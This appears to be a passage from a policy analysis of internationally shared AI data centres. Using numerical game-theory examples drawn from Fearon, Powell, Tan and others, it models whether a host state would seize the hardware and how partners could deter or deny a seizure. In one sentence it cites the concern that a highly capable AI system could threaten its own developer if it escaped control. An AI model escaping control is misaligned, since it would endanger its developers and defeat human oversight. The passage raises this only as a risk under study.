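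The credibility problem is greater for partners than for Taiwan, which would hold its plants until the invaders arrived. Partners would have to reach into a building that the host's troops may already control. Disabling the hardware remotely may be a less drastic solution. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, could do this to its machines in Taiwan. A supplier abroad can do so without sending aircraft or asking a defeated government to destroy its own factories.

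## Does deterrence hold when seizure promises a decisive, lasting advantage?

If a host believes that seizure will give it a decisive advantage, the threat of punishment probably won't stop it. The gain would far outweigh any penalty, and a host that succeeds may escape the penalty altogether. Only near-certain denial would deter it. But nobody knows whether AI can give a state such an advantage. Seized hardware would also probably need time to produce one, so the partners may still be able to act before it does.

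### A prize ten times as large

In the base example, the prize (V) was 300, staying in the agreement (S) was worth 100, and the host expected to lose 130 from punishment and the lost hostage. If V is 3,000 and nothing else changes, seizure is worth 1,970 to the host, almost twenty times as much as staying in. To deter it with penalties alone, the partners would have to raise the expected loss from 130 to 2,000. With penalties unchanged, they would have to raise the chance of denial (*d*) from 0.3 to about 0.92. Doubling every penalty would lower the required chance only to 0.88.

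This assumes that the host pays the penalties whether or not it succeeds. A host with a decisive advantage could instead force the partners to lift their sanctions and return whatever they hold. If success brings that kind of immunity, the host pays only when denial works, and it refrains only if

S ≥ (1 − d)V − d(rP + hH)

Even the original prize of 300 now tempts the host. The host still expects 210 from the prize, but it now loses the 130 only 30 percent of the time, for an average loss of 39. Seizure is therefore worth 171 instead of 80, which is more than the 100 from staying in.

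| Prize (V) | Chance of denial needed if the host always pays | Chance of denial needed if success brings immunity |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 400 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Immunity makes most difference when the prize is moderate. When it is enormous, the penalties hardly count anyway.

Partners could try to reach 0.92 by combining safeguards. Three safeguards that each stop the host 60 percent of the time would together stop it about 94 percent of the time if they failed independently. They might not fail independently, because the same soldiers and engineers would be attacking all three at one site. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study AI chips that would enforce international rules from inside the device. They note that extracting a powerful model from such a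 system may require compromising only one chip.

The partners can also make loyalty more valuable. The example keeps S at 100 while the prize grows tenfold, but better AI would also benefit a loyal host if the project shares the proceeds. If S also grows tenfold, to 1,000, the chance of denial the partners need falls from 0.92 to about 0.62. The host would have to believe that the partners will still share the proceeds once the project earns them.

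### Why promises fail when power shifts quickly

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when a deal would leave both of them better off. He illustrates one answer with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise to leave him alone.

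Fearon points out that the gunslingers can't rely on future dealings to keep each other honest, because the one who is cheated is dead. Partners who lost all their power after a seizure would be in much the same position, since the host would no longer care whether they cooperated.

A patient host is no easier to deter either. Patience makes the agreement's yearly benefits worth more to the host, but it does the same for a lasting prize, which also yields benefits every year. Suppose the agreement yields 10 a year and the prize 300 a year, and the host values next year's benefits at 0.9 of this year's. The agreement is then worth 100 in total (S) and the prize 3,000 (V). If the host instead values next year's benefits at 0.95 of this year's, both totals double. Because the penalties stay the same, the partners then need a slightly higher chance of denial, about 0.95.

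Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that deals tend to break down when power shifts sharply in a short time, specifically when one side's power will grow by more than the two sides save by not fighting. This can happen even if neither side misjudges the other. A deal that both prefer to fighting always exists, but the side growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep it.

A numerical example illustrates Powell's condition. Suppose a joint project yields 10 a year and states value next year's yield at 0.9 of this year's, making the project worth 100 in total. The host and its partners could fight for sole control, but fighting would destroy a fifth of that value. With even odds of winning, each side would expect 40 from fighting, or 80 between them, so peace saves 20.

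Now suppose everyone knows that the host's chance of winning will rise to 60 percent next year. From then on, the host will accept no less than 48, leaving up to 52 for the partners. Its best offer, which also gives them all of this year's benefits, is worth 56.8 to them today. That is more than the 40 they expect from fighting now, so a peaceful deal is possible. If the host's chance will instead jump to 90 percent next year, it will accept no less than 72 from then on. Its best offer is then worth only 35.2 today, so the partners do better by fighting immediately. If the same rise were spread evenly over ten years, the deal would hold throughout.

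The partners in this example fight because they fear the peace they would have to accept once the host is stronger, not because they expect an attack. Fearon makes the same point about declining states in preventive wars. A sudden jump in AI capability could therefore lead either side to break a hardware agreement. The host might seize the site because it can, or the partners might disable the site because they expect to be unable to next year.

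Powell adds that an advantage in striking first works like a shift in power. If the host passes up a chance to seize the site, the partners gain time to lock the weights or move them abroad. Each side may then act early mainly because it fears that the other will.

Fearon suggests that the rising state could give away some of its new strength. In the old European balance of power, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some as well. A host could similarly let partners install equal numbers of new chips at home and hold usable copies of each new model. It might agree to this to avoid being attacked, but it would have to agree before it became strong enough to refuse.

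### Penalties that shrink and governments that change

Patell and Guest identify two difficulties with American promises of restraint that also apply to a host's promises to its partners.

They call the first the power shift problem. A promise has to restrain the state after AI has strengthened it, when costs that look large today may be trivial. If seizure made the host ten times richer, and it judged losses relative to its wealth, the loss of 130 in the base example would matter to it only as much as a loss of 13 does now. With V at 300, seizure would be worth 197, even if the partners carried out every threat as planned.

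A bad reputation may also matter less to a state that expects a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to foreign adversaries if the country seemed to gain by it. Other governments punish a state for cheating through later dealings, which a dominant state might not need. Patell and Guest think reputation would still matter somewhat, because a country might prefer being an admired and prosperous leader to being a tyrant, but they don't expect this to be enough by itself to deter seizure.

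In the type shift problem, the state's aims change, either because a new government takes office or because leaders who sincerely rejected domination reconsider when it comes within reach. Partners who trust the current government therefore still have to plan for later ones. If each new government has an independent 10 percent chance of being willing to seize the hardware, the chance that at least one of the next five will be willing is 41 percent.

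As Patell and Guest point out, costly gestures do little to identify a trustworthy state. An ambitious host has even more reason than a loyal one to avoid alarming its partners, because it expects to gain more if they leave it alone. It will therefore make the same gestures and wait. A payment restrains the host only if the host must keep its word to get the money back, as with escrow.

### A race without a second strike

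A large enough catastrophe might be expected to deter everyone. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a race to build AGI it does not. Tan, a finance researcher, revised the paper in May 2026. In the model, two states compete to deploy AGI first. It turns out to be safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both states suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them C, no matter which one deployed it. Deployment costs the leader I, and the follower gets a share *f* of the prize. The two states can expect:

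- leader: (1 − *f*)πV − (1 − π)C − I
- follower: *f*πV − (1 − π)C

The catastrophe would harm both states equally, so it doesn't affect a state's choice between leading and following. Leading is better whenever V is above I/((1 − 2*f*)π).

For example, let V be 200, π 0.8, C 1,000 and I 80, and let the follower get nothing. The leader expects to lose 120 and the follower 200. Each state would therefore rather deploy first than follow, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", which here runs from 100 to 350. A worse catastrophe widens the range. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the range would run from 100 to 2,600.

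Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state can avoid retaliation by not attacking. In the same example, attacking then makes sense only for a prize above 350, or above 2,600 if retaliation is ten times worse, so threatening more damage makes an attack less likely. In Tan's AGI race, waiting doesn't protect a state from catastrophe, because its rival may cause one anyway. The loser also has no second strike, because it can no longer hurt a winner that dominates it.

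But Tan models a race between developers, whereas a host considering a seizure can also stay in the joint project and keep its share. If it seizes the hardware and works alone, it may cause a catastrophe that the project would have avoided, so the danger still counts against seizure. Tan's reasoning fits better if the host expects a country outside the project to deploy first. The host might then think that by staying loyal it would give up the prize without being any safer.

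A host might also seize the hardware because it considers itself more careful than its partners. In Tan's model, a state that thinks its own AGI is ten percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's gains an extra payoff of 100 from going first if a catastrophe would reduce its payoff by 1,000. This added incentive to race grows with the severity of the possible catastrophe.

The model's conclusion depends heavily on the loser getting almost nothing. In the example, giving the loser a 25 percent share would raise the prize needed to start a race from 100 to 200, and a 40 percent share would raise it to 500. With equal shares, neither state would gain by going first. Tan defends a share near zero by arguing that AGI would improve itself and dominate in every field, including military power. That is a forecast about the technology that the mathematics cannot confirm. A loser might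 still trade with the winner, copy its methods or protect itself with nuclear weapons. Partners in a joint project could also keep chips and copies of the model, so they would not start from zero.

Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful result partly because their model lets the winner's advantage vary. When they reduce it from total to 70 percent, the two states prefer a joint pause under a wider range of conditions. Greater uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible has a similar effect. The states in their model can also avoid the catastrophe by both pausing, whereas Tan assumes that the race is already under way and the rival will not stop.

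One of Tan's two proposed remedies is for states to deposit money that they would lose if they deployed an AGI without an independent safety certificate. To reflect the two states' combined interests, the deposit would have to be twice each state's loss from the catastrophe, or 2,000 in the example. Tan accepts that nobody could post a deposit that large for a global catastrophe, and that a state might willingly forfeit a smaller one to gain dominance.

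The other remedy is a treaty that shares the winnings. In the example, a guaranteed share of about 42 percent for the follower would be enough to stop states from deploying too early. But a winner that dominated everyone else could stop sharing. Shared hardware may have an advantage over a promise alone, because each partner can hold part of the prize on its own territory from the start.

### Could AI give a state a decisive advantage?

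Patell and Guest say it is not at all clear that AI can provide a decisive advantage. For that, a state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level, which would require several demanding technical conditions to hold at once.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, identify two conditions for a decisive military advantage. Military power would have to improve extremely rapidly, because rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement or interfere before it was complete. The improvement would also have to undermine existing deterrents, above all nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that both conditions would be met, to show that a race would be dangerous even if its supporters were right that winning would bring a decisive advantage.

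The nuclear condition is especially hard to meet. Suppose a rival has 200 warheads, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying or intercepting each one. On average two would get through, and the chance of stopping all 200 would be only 13 percent. To be 90 percent sure of stopping them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95 percent per warhead. These figures assume that the warheads survive or fail independently. An AI that cut the links between commanders and their missiles might disable all the warheads together, but the attacker could hardly test this beforehand.

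Nuclear weapons would be of limited help to most partners, because they have none. A nuclear-armed partner would be unlikely to use its weapons over a seized data centre. Its arsenal might keep an American host from subjugating it, which would make seizure less valuable, but it would not get the hardware back or protect a non-nuclear partner such as the Netherlands.

Because a decisive advantage is so valuable, even a small chance of gaining one may be enough to persuade a host to seize the hardware. Suppose the advantage is worth 3,000, and the hardware is worth 300 without it. The table shows how confident the host can be of gaining the advantage and still refrain, with the other threats as before.

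| Chance of denial (*d*) | The host refrains if its chance of a decisive advantage is below |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1% |
| 0.6 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 74% |

Allowing for immunity would lower these figures only slightly, but they assume the host is indifferent to risk. Leaders content with the agreement may well refuse to risk it for a 10 percent chance of dominance, while leaders who think they are about to lose everything might accept much worse odds. If denial is weak, the partners depend on the host having the first kind of leader.

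The AI itself is another reason for caution. Katzke and Futerman observe that a system able to defeat the armed forces of great powers would also threaten its own developer if it escaped control. They think control is hardest to keep during rapid improvement, which is also what would give a state its advantage.

### How much of the advantage comes from the hardware

A host that seizes a data centre gets its chips and perhaps readable weights, but not necessarily the people who know how to make better models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of building and training models, has been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, reports that the company trained most of the models it released in 2026 with fewer than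 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that were the most capable of their time.

That is less than a tenth of the amount that members of Intelsat for AGI would initially be allowed to use without the project's approval. A member with good enough methods could therefore train a leading model on its own chips without breaking the treaty. The host would gain less by seizing the shared hardware, because it could get much of what it wanted from its own chips. But the joint project would also be less valuable to everyone else.

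Better methods can also make up for fewer chips. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less computing power each year to train a model of a given ability. At that rate, partners with a tenth as many chips as the host could match its current model after about 15 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year for developers who are catching up, which would shorten the delay to between seven and ten months. Both calculations hold only if the partners know the latest methods, and the host would be improving its own models in the meantime.

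DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, shows how far a developer can get with limited hardware. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that American export controls limited the company's access to the best chips, and that the model's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours. A site with 10,000 of the chips DeepSeek used could complete that run in about 12 days.

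Hardware still matters. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better methods. Epoch AI finds that some of the most valuable advances help mainly at large scale. It estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training 10 to 50 times more efficient at large scale, while a smaller innovation did not make training more efficient.

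In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), investment in computing power also produces algorithmic progress. The abilities of AI systems therefore grow in proportion to the growth in computing power, and software alone cannot drive an explosion. If the model is right, a host cut off from new chips would slow down in both computing power and algorithms, so a seizure would be less likely to bring a lasting lead. But if AI systems can improve their own methods on a fixed number of chips, one seizure might be enough to secure that lead.

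The site's value to the host depends on what else the host has. A country with leading AI companies could combine the chips with its own methods and researchers, and the United States is in the best position to do so. A small host with a large data centre and few researchers would gain mainly from running the finished model, if it could read the weights.

### Retaliation against the clock

The host becomes immune only once it has its advantage, so until then the partners can still stop the project or punish the host. Their chances depend on how long the host needs to gain the advantage and how soon they begin. In the next table, the partners have a 20 percent chance of stopping the project in each month that they try, by sabotage, remote switches or other means.

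| Months the host needs | Partners begin at once | Partners begin after 2 months | Partners begin after 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 98% | 97% | 89% |
| 12 | 93% | 89% | 59% |
| 6 | 74% | 59% | 0% |
| 3 | 49% | 20% | 0% |

With V at 3,000 and immunity after success, the partners need a chance of about 93 percent. If the host needs a year, they can reach that only by starting on the first day. If the host needs six months, even starting on the first day would not be enough.

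Faster AI research gives partners less time to respond to a seizure. Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast in autumn 2026 as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). A host that achieved the same speed-up could do twelve months' work in six. If its partners took two months to respond, their chance of stopping it would fall from 89 to 59 percent.

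Outsiders may struggle to tell how fast a host is developing AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR, which evaluates AI systems, had found most informative. Anthropic had invited the assessment, and a host that had just expelled foreign inspectors would reveal much less.

Penalties also have to arrive in time. In the base example with a prize of 300, seizure is worth 171 if a successful host escapes every penalty. If the partners destroy the hostage on the first day, the host cannot get it back, and seizure is worth only 115, close to the 100 the host gets by staying in.

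A host that seizes the site before the most powerful model is finished has to complete it under attack, so it has another reason to wait until the partners have helped to finish it. The partners therefore have to be most alert just before a major new model is finished, which is also a good time to change the keys and check the switches.

### When partners fear subjugation

The larger the prize, the more the partners stand to lose, so they have more reason to carry out their threats. Suppose attacking a seized site would do the partners 200 units of harm and have an even chance of stopping the host. If the seizure would otherwise do them 100 units of harm, attacking prevents 50 on average, which is less than the harm it causes. Attacking becomes worthwhile if the seizure would leave them subjugated, a harm of 1,000, because it then prevents 500 on average. A host that would ignore the threat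 over an ordinary data centre should therefore take it more seriously when seizure promises a decisive advantage.

The partners have a reason to attack only while an attack can still prevent the host from gaining a decisive advantage. After that, retaliating would hurt them and achieve nothing except revenge. Their threats are therefore most believable in the weeks after a seizure and least believable once the host has the advantage.

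Fear also makes partners more willing to attack on weak evidence. If they rate the harm of subjugation at 1,000, an attack seems worthwhile to them once they think a suspected seizure is more than 40 percent likely to be real. If they rate it at 10,000, the threshold falls to 4 percent. Suppose the host attempts a seizure in 2 percent of years, and the partners' warning system detects 90 percent of real attempts but gives a false alarm in 5 percent of the other years. Only 27 percent of its alarms would be real. Partners who rate the harm at 10,000 would still attack after every alarm, and nearly three out of four of their attacks would be against a loyal host.

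A host that knew this might seize the hardware to protect itself. Better monitoring would reduce false alarms, but Tan argues that it can create another danger near the end of a race. A state that can see its rival is about to win may rush out an unsafe AGI of its own. Partners who saw a host preparing to take over could do the same with the chips they control.

Countries outside the project may be even more nervous, because they have neither a share in it nor a switch they can use. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before one state reaches superintelligence and concludes that the inability to make binding promises adds significantly to the risk of a pre-emptive war. Katzke and Futerman think that China or Russia might consider a limited attack on American data centres less dangerous than letting the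 United States reach superintelligence. An outsider might strike a shared site for the same reason, even if the host had kept every promise.

History gives some grounds for concern. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently believed strongly in that advantage, it became a concern only late in the crisis. Patell and Guest note that researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive war over AI is.

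Partners can reduce the harm from a false alarm by responding first with something they can undo. If switching off the chips for a few days means a loss of 10 for them instead of 200, they can act on a doubtful warning and investigate afterwards. A loyal host would lose some computing time but would not come under attack. It would still need a firm date for getting its chips back, or it might suspect that the partners had taken the hardware for themselves.
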